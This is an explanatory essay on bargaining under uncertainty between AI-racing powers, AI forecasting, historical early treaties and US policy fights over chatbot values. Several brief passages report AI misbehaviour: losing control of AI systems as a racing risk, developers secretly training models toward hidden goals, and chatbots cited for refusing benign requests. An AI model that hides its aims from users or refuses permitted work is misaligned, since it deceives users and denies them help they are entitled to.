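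At even odds, racing for the prize has an expected score of 2. A guaranteed 100 units also scores 2, so each country would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 to racing. Together they need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be by racing. A deal therefore leaves a *surplus* of 9,800 units, which they can divide however they like.

If the leader's chance of winning is q, racing is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10^(4q) units, and as much to the other side as a guaranteed 10^(4(1 − q)) units. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts.

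| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 (98%) |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 (60%) |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 (37%) |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 (9%) |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%. At 99%, some deal would still suit both sides, but the leader would insist on at least 91% of everything.

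If the weaker side waits in the hope that news will bring the odds closer to even, the surplus shrinks on average. Suppose the leader's chance is 80% today, which makes the surplus 8,409, and news next month is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%. (If the two sides could predict which way the news would go, they would already have changed their estimate.) The surplus would rise to 9,353 at 70% but fall to 6,016 at 90%. The average is 7,685, which is 724 less than today's surplus. Waiting reduces the average surplus from any starting point because every 25 percentage points added to the leader's chance multiply its minimum demand by ten, so a move towards certainty removes more surplus than an equal move towards parity adds.

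The leader may still want to wait. Suppose each side always gets the least it would accept plus half of the surplus. If they sign today at 80%, the leader gets 5,789 units and the weaker side gets 4,211. If they wait for the news and then sign, the leader's prospects are worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,091 units, and the weaker side's are worth only 3,759. So the leader gains about 300 units by delaying, and the weaker side loses about 450. The weaker side could offer the leader an extra 375 units to sign now, which would leave both better off than if they waited. On these assumptions the two should always be able to agree early, but the weaker side has to give up part of its share to the leader.

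The fall in surplus may overstate the harm from delay. Suppose two evenly matched powers could sign for 5,000 units each, but wait for a forecast that will give one of them a 90% chance of coming out ahead. The surplus falls by 3,784, but there are still 10,000 units to divide. If they then sign a deal on the same terms, the favoured side gets 6,989 and the other gets 3,011. Before the forecast, each side would value that prospect at about 4,587 guaranteed units, only about 8% less than it would get by signing immediately. The much larger danger is that they never sign the later deal, in which case each side's prospects before the forecast would be worth only 100 units.

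The surplus also doesn't fall much until the odds become very lopsided. At 60–40 it is still 97% of the total, and at 70–30 it is 94%. A forecast that only slightly favoured one side would give neither side much reason to abandon a deal.

### What has to be true for this to work

Both powers in the model dislike risk. If they had linear values like Ruth's, the side with a 90% chance of winning would demand about 9,000 units and the other side about 1,000, which leaves nothing to gain from a deal. Two such sides would have nothing to gain at any odds, so they would lose nothing when a forecast arrived. If only Ruth has linear values and Ivan has logarithmic ones, a deal at even odds has a surplus of about 4,900 units. A forecast that gave Ruth a 90% chance would cut this to about 1,000.

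The two sides also have to agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, each demands 6,310 units, which adds up to 12,620 when there are only 10,000 to divide. A private forecast can also prevent a deal. Suppose Ivan's side has a much better forecasting system and offers Ruth an even split. She may reasonably suspect that Ivan has learned he is likely to lose, and reject an offer she would have accepted if neither side had the system.

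Forethought further assumes that the winner keeps the bargain after winning, which no court could force a superpower to do.

People can also make deals about uncertainties other than who will win. In one of Forethought's examples, there is an even chance that a valuable new resource will become available. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if it does and 10 if it doesn't. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does, so he agrees to give her 30 units in the good case in return for 8 in the bad case. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's falls to 44, but he prefers the deal because it guarantees him at least 18.

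Ruth and Ivan could make a similar bargain that depends on whether software can feel anything. If it can't, Ruth has much less use for distant galaxies. She could promise Ivan most of hers in that case, in return for some of his if software can feel. Forethought suggests that the parties to such a deal could let a future AI model decide the question, on terms they had agreed beforehand. They would have to sign before they knew the answer, because afterwards one of them would have no reason to give up any galaxies.

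### Three countries and a climate treaty

Economists have studied the same problem in climate treaties, where countries may learn during negotiations how much each stands to gain. Na and Shin showed in 1998 that countries can form a larger coalition if they negotiate before they find out. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, by Finus and Pintassilgo, explains Na and Shin's model and tests how far the result extends.

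In a simple example, three countries each decide how much to cut their emissions. Each country's cost is half the square of its own cut. For each unit of total cuts, one country gains 1, another gains 2 and the third gains 3, but at first nobody knows which country will gain which amount. Countries that join a treaty choose the cuts that are best for its members as a group.

Before the three countries learn their positions, each expects to gain 2 from every unit that any of them cuts. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18. Each country then expects a benefit of 36 at a cost of 18, for a net gain of 18. If one country stayed out, it would cut only 2 units and the others would cut 4 each. It would expect a benefit of 20 at a cost of 2, which is also a net gain of 18. In Na and Shin's model, a country joins when it has nothing to gain by staying out, so all three sign.

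Once they know their positions, the treaty falls apart:

| | Low-benefit country | Middle country | High-benefit country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Low-benefit country leaves | 10.5 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| Nobody cooperates | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

The low-benefit country gains nothing from full cooperation, so it leaves. The middle country then does slightly better alone than with one partner, so it leaves too. The countries end up with little more than half of what they would have gained if they had signed without knowing who would come out ahead.

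Payments can save the treaty. If the high-benefit country gives 11.5 to the low-benefit country and 0.5 to the middle one, the high-benefit country ends up with 24, the low-benefit country with 11.5 and the middle one with 18.5. Each then does better than it would by leaving the treaty while the other two stayed, and the total is back to 54.

Finus and Pintassilgo find similar effects with more countries. Without payments, three countries cooperate if they decide before learning their benefits, but only the two with the most to gain cooperate if they decide afterwards. With suitable payments, coalitions formed after learning can grow larger than three if there are at least nine countries, and the countries gain more in total by learning first if there are at least ten. Differences between countries then help, because a coalition of unlike countries has more to gain by coordinating its cuts.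 Countries can also keep the coalition of three by joining before they learn their benefits and choosing their cuts afterwards.

In their model, learning does no harm if all countries will benefit equally and are unsure only how much. The coalition stays the same size, and the countries can match their cuts to the size of the problem. The paper concludes that ignorance is most likely to help when countries know roughly what the total gain will be but not who will get it.

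Even knowledge about a shared danger can backfire, however. Finus and Pintassilgo note that Kolstad and Alistair Ulph, who used a simpler model, also found that learning tends to lower the total benefit. Suppose each of 20 countries can pay 1 to cut its emissions, and each cut will be worth either 0.15 or 0.65 to every country, with equal odds. If the countries learn that it is worth 0.15, seven must join for a joint effort to be worthwhile for its members. If they learn that it is worth 0.65, two are enough, and the other 18 don't cut their emissions. So fewer countries join when the danger is greater. The total gain is 14 in the mild case and 24 in the severe one, an average of 19. If the countries have to decide without knowing, they expect a cut to be worth 0.4, three of them join, and the average gain is 21.

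This advantage disappears if the countries are very afraid of the worst case. They would then plan as if each cut were worth 0.65, so only two would join, and the average gain would fall to 14. In the model of the two powers, dislike of risk was the reason to sign early, because one power's loss would be the other's gain and they could insure each other. Countries that all face the same damage can't insure each other.

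The historical evidence is mixed too. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of more than a century of treaties to control infectious diseases, which found that governments were unlikely to cooperate while they disagreed about which measures worked, and cooperated only once the uncertainty had shrunk. Kolstad also notes that President George W. Bush cited incomplete science when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, while the European Union argued that the uncertainty was a reason to act before it was too late.

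Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, so the models' tiny coalitions are not realistic predictions. But the models distinguish between two kinds of information that a forecast about AI could provide. Information about who will win tends to break up agreements unless the winners compensate the losers, while information about how much everyone stands to lose often helps agreement.

### How well can AI forecast?

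AI systems now predict many ordinary events about as well as *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

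Some ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second group, which no company's AI had done before.

The superforecasters' predictions in this comparison date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that newer AI systems are being measured against an outdated human baseline. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own organisation, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known answers are short-range and based on data.

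ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price for market questions. Dominus (2026) found that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on the test, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone, so the system added information that the market price lacked.

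Contests with people who are still competing show the same rapid progress. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places.

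de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and he thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He still finds that AI systems are sometimes too confident and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make.

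Ivan needs to know how his side's chance of control would change if he funded the cure, which is a harder kind of forecast than most of these tests measure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

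Even a correct conditional forecast could mislead Ivan. For example, donors might tend to fund medical AI in years when Ruth's allies are already ahead. Her side would then be more likely to win in years when the project is funded, even if the project did nothing to help her side. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is testing AI systems on a strategy game called *Freeciv*. Researchers can't rerun history, but they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what difference it makes.

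A forecast of which country will lead in AI also depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have a poor record on that. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, but it did. Governments and companies also keep much of their progress secret, and a country that saw a forecast of its own defeat would probably change its plans. Success on short-range questions is therefore weak evidence that AI can predict the balance of power decades ahead. Forecasting the next few months of a close race seems more feasible, and might matter more if a single breakthrough could decide the race.

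### When a forecast could bring rivals together

A good forecast could also make possible a deal that false confidence had ruled out. The two powers that were each 95% certain of winning could not agree, because together they demanded more than there was to divide. If both came to trust a forecast that put the odds at 50–50, each would accept as little as 100 units, and the surplus would return to 9,800. But neither government is likely to trust a system that the other side's companies built.

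Learning of a shared danger could help two sides agree even when one is almost sure to beat the other. Suppose the leader in the model has a 99% chance of winning, so the surplus is only 9% of the total. Both sides then learn that racing carries a 30% chance of disaster, perhaps from losing control of their AI systems, and that a disaster would leave each with 1 unit. If a deal would remove that danger, the leader would now accept as little as 592 units, and the surplus would rise to 94%. Two sides with linear values, who had nothing to gain from a deal before, would have a surplus of about 30%.

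Unlike the benefit of insurance, this one remains even when both sides know who would win. Ruth could be certain that she would beat Ivan in any race they both survived and still prefer a deal that removed the danger. She might offer him little of the future, though, because she would need his cooperation only while he could keep the race going.

The two kinds of news may also be hard to separate. To estimate how dangerous a race would be, a forecaster needs to know how close the two sides are and how fast each is moving. The same information would help show which side is likely to win.

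## What happened when earlier technologies made idle disagreements live?

Governments have sometimes agreed to forbid something that nobody could yet do. Britain banned growing human embryos beyond 14 days when no laboratory could keep one alive for much more than a week. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up any claim to the Moon before either had landed a person there. Twelve countries stopped arguing over who owned Antarctica long before anyone could have mined it. People who disagreed about what should eventually happen could accept these rules partly because they gave up so little by doing so. As the disputed acts came closer to being possible, the embryo limit came under pressure, countries split over what the ban on claims in space covers, and the rules for Antarctica became stricter.

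### The 14-day limit on embryos

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) describes opinions that no compromise could reconcile. Some people told the committee that an embryo had the same right to life as a child, and others that it was only a collection of cells. The members never settled what an embryo is, but they agreed that it should have some protection in law. A majority recommended allowing research up to 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime.

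The committee accepted that embryo development is continuous, with no obvious stopping point, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. The British Medical Association suggested 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17. People who cared only about pain could argue for a limit a few days before the nervous system begins to form at 22 or 23 days, to be safe. The committee chose 14 because the primitive streak, which marks the start of an embryo's development as an individual, appears at about day 15. Warnock later gave a more practical reason, that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*).

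Many people never accepted the compromise. Three committee members opposed embryo research altogether, and four others opposed creating embryos for it. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned such research, but it ran out of time. When Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law in 1990, it overrode those who thought an embryo was a person. The people who agreed on the limit were mostly willing to allow some research, and their idle disagreement was about whether it should ever go past two weeks.

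Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that the 14-day limit was an academic question for decades, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments to stay within the limit. Ethicists soon called for a review. BioEdge reports that one of them, John Harris, wanted to add a week and thought the original rule rested on outmoded values.

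On 26 May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, relaxed its 14-day limit on human embryo research (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). It set no new limit and recommended that reviewers judge longer experiments case by case. It also wanted meaningful public engagement before countries changed their rules (Bristows, *Human embryo research*). In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending the legal limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Each project would also need to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce.

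The law hasn't changed. In July 2025 the health department had no plans to extend the limit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no time to reform the 1990 Act in the current session, according to Hansard (2026). Scientists in Britain must still destroy embryos at 14 days, even though they might be able to keep them growing for longer.

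Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a symbol of what the public would tolerate. Scientists accepted it when it barely restricted them and began asking for an extension once it limited their work. She also points out that the public hears about the benefits of longer experiments from the scientists who would gain most from doing them.

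The timing fits both her account and a more charitable one. Someone who always thought the benefits of embryo research justified it had no reason to ask for a 20-day limit when nobody could grow embryos that long. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomes the new proposal because scientists understand so little about the weeks after day 14, when organs such as the heart begin to form. He could think this without having changed his mind about embryos. On either account, scientists' support for the limit was a truce, because it depended on the limit barely restricting their research.

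People who don't do embryo research seem more attached to having a limit. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes a discussion with more than 200 people across the UK, about 100 of whom met six times in early 2026. Most wanted a fixed limit in law but disagreed on where to set it. They also agreed that research should never continue once an embryo might be sentient or feel pain. Estimates of when a fetus could first feel pain start at around 12 weeks, far longer than laboratories can grow embryos. A limit based on sentience or pain therefore wouldn't restrict any current research, just as the 14-day limit didn't restrict any in 1984.

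A 30-day limit would also be later than any limit the Warnock Committee could date. The Nuffield Council now cites the chance to study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, as a reason to continue research, although in 1984 this stage was a possible reason to stop. Opponents of all embryo research are no more satisfied with 30 days than they were with 14. LifeNews' *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (2026), an article by a British anti-abortion group, describes the plan as a wish to kill more unborn babies for "grisly research".

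Technology has also opened a way round the 14-day rule. Scientists can now turn stem cells into structures that mimic an early embryo. They do this without fertilising an egg, so the 14-day count has no starting point. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that these models fall outside Britain's rules, apart from a voluntary code that a Cambridge research group and a charity published in 2024. In Australia, a legal interpretation that treats the models as embryos has effectively halted the research.

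### Who may own what they dig up in space?

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, neither could be sure of winning the race to the Moon. Article II rules out "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Each superpower gave up the chance to own the Moon in return for protection against the other owning it. This is close to Buchanan's description of a bargain made behind a veil of uncertainty.

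The treaty left open whether a company that digs up lunar ice would own it. Supporters of mining compare space to the high seas, where no country owns the water but a fishing crew owns its catch. They can add that nobody seriously objected when both superpowers kept the Moon rocks they brought back. Critics answer that lunar ice, unlike a fish stock, does not replenish itself. They read the treaty to mean that a country that lets its companies take everything of value from a crater has appropriated the crater "by means of use", even if it never formally claims the territory.

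In 1979 negotiators at the United Nations tried to settle the matter with the Moon Agreement, which makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". They put off the hard question of how to govern mining, and countries that joined promised to set up an international system once mining was "about to become feasible". Fewer than 20 countries have ever joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and left in January 2024, after signing a rival set of principles.

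Those principles grew out of American policy. In November 2015 Congress gave US citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while denying that this was a claim to sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, affirming that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. More than 50 countries have now signed the accords, but China and Russia have not.

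UN members are still trying to agree. A working group of the UN space committee's legal subcommittee circulated draft principles in March 2025, and its chair reported on its progress in April 2026. His timetable, given in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, was to hold up to six more meetings and reach consensus by 2027. The first of those meetings took place on 24 September, according to Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*.

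The drafts leave much in dispute. The *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*, from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), separates out a group of provisions on which members have no common understanding. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes one of these provisions, a sentence about extraction nearly identical to one the Artemis countries have already signed. Even the preamble is unsettled. UNOOSA's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* puts square brackets around a passage describing outer space as "the province of all humankind", a phrase very close to one that both superpowers accepted in 1967.

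No country has claimed the Moon, so the original agreement still stands, but a new dispute has arisen that could make it much less valuable. The most useful ice probably lies in a limited number of permanently dark craters near the lunar poles, and the Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones" around each operation, where others are expected to coordinate before they approach. Similarly, if Ruth and Ivan agreed that nobody could own a galaxy, but Ruth was free to turn all its matter into computers, Ivan would get very little from their agreement.

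### Antarctica

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. In December 1959 all nine countries, with Belgium, Japan and South Africa, signed the Antarctic Treaty. Countries could keep their existing claims but not make new ones, and nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken its position.

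That last provision directly addresses the more serious kind of erosion, in which people reject a useful act because it shifts later control (d in the earlier formula). The treaty's negotiators set d to zero as far as the law could, by ensuring that a country that builds a research station gains no better legal claim to the ice beneath it. Its neighbours therefore have less reason to object.

The Antarctic Treaty's negotiators left minerals out because the subject could have wrecked the talks. In 1973 a drilling ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. In 1977 the treaty's voting members agreed to hold off mining while they negotiated. The convention they finished in Wellington in June 1988 would have allowed mining, but only in areas that a new commission had agreed by consensus to open, and only under environmental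 controls.

The convention could not take effect unless the countries that claimed territory ratified it. In 1989 Australia and France refused to support it and called for a complete ban on mining. That January an Argentine supply ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Environmental groups and the French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau campaigned against the convention, and no country ratified it. In October 1991 the treaty's members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol took effect in 1998.

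The mining ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Until 2048, the voting members can change it only unanimously. From then on, any of them can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would require a binding set of rules for mining, and all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify the change. The United States held out for a way to leave. If a conference voted to lift the ban and the change had not taken force three years later, a country could give two years' notice and withdraw, which could not happen before 2053.

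The Antarctic case is the best evidence here that agreement can survive, or even grow stronger, as a disputed act becomes more feasible. When governments had to decide whether to permit mining, many of their citizens turned out to care more about the wilderness than about the minerals. But mining was still not commercially attractive. The price of oil collapsed in 1986, and nobody had found a deposit worth the cost of working through moving ice and months of darkness. The ban therefore cost mining companies very little, much as the 14-day limit barely restricted embryologists in 1984.

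A stronger test would be a rich deposit that someone could extract cheaply. Russia has surveyed Antarctic waters for oil and gas and describes the work as science, which the protocol permits. In 2024 the geographer Klaus Dodds told British MPs that it might really be prospecting. The treaty's members, including Russia, had reaffirmed the mining ban in 2021.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Embryos | Space | Antarctica |
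|---|---|---|---|
| Who stood to gain from the disputed act? | Researchers, and perhaps patients | Countries and companies that could get there first | Hardly anyone soon |
| Was the rule a clear line? | Yes, for embryos from fertilised eggs | Yes for territory, no for resources | Yes, after 1991 |
| How hard is it to change or leave? | Parliament can change it by a majority vote | A country can leave on a year's notice | Very hard before 2048, and still hard afterwards |
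| Was the disagreement about values or shares? | Mostly values | Mostly shares | Shares at first, then increasingly values |
| What had happened by late 2026? | Law unchanged, with growing pressure to extend it | Territorial ban intact, with a split over resources | Stricter than at the start |

The first row probably explains the most. Both of the agreements now under strain had a group with the skill to do the disputed thing and a good reason to do it. In Antarctica, the organised side wanted a ban. This suggests asking of any early agreement who will be able to act first and what they will then have to give up to keep the rule, because signing a rule against something they can't yet do doesn't show that they will keep it.

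Clear rules don't prevent pressure to change them, but they make changes visible. British scientists cannot reinterpret the 14-day limit, so they have to persuade Parliament to change it, which gives their opponents a chance to reply. The US Congress passed a law that relied on one reading of "appropriation" in the Outer Space Treaty, without needing to amend or leave the treaty, and dozens of other countries then accepted a similar reading. When countries can reinterpret a rule this easily, the difficulty of withdrawing hardly matters. A clear rule also has to cover later inventions, as the embryo models show.

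A complete ban can be an attractive way to end a dispute over shares. Countries that could not agree on how to divide the money from Antarctic mining could agree to ban the mining. A ban is much less neutral when people disagree about values. A ban on settling distant galaxies, for example, would suit Ivan but not Ruth. For the same reason, someone who thinks an embryo is a person and someone who thinks it is a collection of cells cannot treat any number of days as a fair, even split.

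Postponing negotiations over mining had mixed results. The Moon Agreement's members promised to negotiate when mining was near, but the countries most likely to mine never joined. Antarctica's negotiators also left minerals for later, and they eventually agreed to ban mining. They already had a treaty that all the main rivals valued, regular meetings, and a pause on mining while they talked. For bargains over AI, Forethought suggests expiry dates or a narrow scope, either of which would leave some matters for later negotiation.

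Three cases can't show how often early agreements erode. Suppose we count the embryo limit and the space ban as eroding and Antarctica as holding. A random sample of three would give this two-to-one result about 38% of the time whether half or four-fifths of all such agreements erode. These cases also aren't a random sample, because the agreements are famous partly for the arguments they caused. In 1995, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and few people now discuss that ban. A different choice of cases could easily make early agreement look sturdier.

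We also cannot know what would have happened without the agreements. Countries might have left the Moon unclaimed anyway, since holding territory there would have cost a fortune and earned nothing. All three rules concerned acts that would leave the losing side able to contest later decisions. Growing an embryo for 20 days does not give an embryologist the power to decide every later question about embryos, and a lunar mine would not have given its owner control of the Earth.

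The negotiators also had a lot of time. Scientists came close to the embryo limit 32 years after the Warnock Committee proposed it, and Congress passed its space mining law 48 years after the Outer Space Treaty. The Antarctic minerals convention took six years to negotiate, and its opponents needed another three to replace it with a ban. If AI made a disputed act possible within months, governments would not have time to repeat that process, even if their citizens felt as strongly about the result.

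## What have governments and AI companies fought over in the values of chatbots?

Politicians started fighting over the values of chatbots less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". Governments could leave lunar mining undecided for decades because nobody was mining the Moon, but a chatbot has to respond as soon as someone asks it why two groups earn different amounts. The company that trained it has already influenced that response. Training it to decline such questions is also a choice that some people will dislike.

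Most of these fights are about present-day politics, so we can learn little from them directly about who should own galaxies. They matter here because they are the first large disputes over who may decide an AI system's values. Ruth and Ivan would care who decides, because if millions of people ask a chatbot whether software can feel anything, the company that trains it could help one side of their disagreement.

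### The order against "woke AI"

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles for the large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

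The order gives three examples of the problem. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. People with very different politics can agree that the first model made a mistake without sharing a theory of fairness, because we know what the Founding Fathers looked like.

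The order also goes well beyond such cases, because its definition of DEI includes building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a user asks why Black Americans own less wealth on average than white Americans. Someone who thinks systemic racism is one of the causes could cite the principle of truthfulness to argue that the model should mention it, while someone who thinks the concept is a dogma could cite the principle of neutrality to argue that the model should leave it out.

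Trump told the budget office to let companies meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. He also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. So a company whose model leaned towards Ruth's views could still sell it to the public, and Ivan could use a different one.

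In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on 11 December 2025, budget office director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Before buying a language model, agencies must ask for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested it, and guidance for users. They must also have a way to tell the vendor about answers that break the principles.

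Agencies that want more information can ask which outputs the company filters out and how the model did on tests for bias, such as matched pairs of questions on political topics. They can also ask whether the company changed the model to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which could include China's or Colorado's. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems anyway. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

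Much of this information comes from the companies themselves. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But closer scrutiny would create another problem, because officials who ran the tests would also have to decide what counts as bias.

### Is hidden ideology a kind of deception?

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a statement applying similar ideas to the AI systems that companies sell to the public. Trump had asked for the statement in a second executive order in December 2025. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek public comments on the proposal until 31 July.

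The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal misleads consumers, and Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. One of the FTC's examples is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

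The FTC does not object to ordinary hallucinations, where a model makes something up because of technical limits, unless the company misleads people about how often they happen. A company could also avoid liability by telling users what its model aims at, but the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service might not be enough.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Colorado's AI Act as its main example of a state law that could push companies into deception. The original act required companies to avoid outputs that could cause *disparate impact*, which happens when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Colorado has since revised the law, but the FTC thinks it may still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.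 A company might alter its model's answers to avoid that liability, and the FTC warns that this could be illegal deception even if the company did it to obey state law. The FTC also argues that the FTC Act overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

Both sides of this dispute can claim to be defending accuracy. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, mentions a LinkedIn system that promoted men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The system may have been accurate if its purpose was to predict who would apply, but if it was meant to find the best person for the job, correcting the bias would have made it more accurate. People have to choose a system's purpose before they can measure its accuracy, and that choice is partly about values.

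The ACLU also argues that turning down a job applicant is conduct rather than speech. On this view, a law against hiring discrimination doesn't force a model to lie any more than a law against selling contraband does. But the ACLU regards developers' choices about what a chatbot may say in conversation as protected speech, much like a newspaper's choice of articles.

### Unlikely allies against the FTC

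Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), go further in their objections and argue that a developer has no neutral model to go back to. The first stage of training teaches a model to match patterns in text, which leaves it unsuitable for many useful tasks. Developers then train it further, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Someone has to choose those people and decide what a good answer looks like, so the finished model always reflects human judgements.

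The groups deny that anyone can say whether a general chatbot is accurate as a whole, because many questions have no single correct answer. They ask readers to imagine a government agency that punished newspapers for promising to report the truth and then slanting their coverage. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in medical diagnosis, where researchers can check an AI system's answers against cases they have already labelled. They also accept that a chatbot can get an individual fact wrong, and that the FTC may pursue specific false claims that harm consumers.

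In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agree with the FTC that Colorado's law threatens free speech but oppose the FTC's proposal. They argue that Americans disagree about guns, immigration, religion and much else, so whatever a chatbot says about these subjects will fall short of what some large group expects. They also ask how the FTC would tell a political agenda from a mistake.

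In one of their examples, the government blocked Anthropic's model Fable 5 over security concerns, and Anthropic released it again with stronger filters that passed some dangerous questions to weaker models. They suggest that under the FTC's theory, this might count as steering users away from what they asked for. Anthropic could probably answer that it had told users about the change. But the example shows that a company may have good reasons to give people something other than the best answer it can produce.

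The ACLU disagrees with Inserra and colleagues about Colorado's law, but neither wants the FTC to judge whether chatbots are free of ideology. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. The agreement also rests partly on a veil of uncertainty, since nobody knows who will run the FTC in ten years. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. Inserra and colleagues imagine a future FTC that prefers answers affirming people's gender identity. A party that expected to control the commission permanently would have less reason to worry about either outcome.

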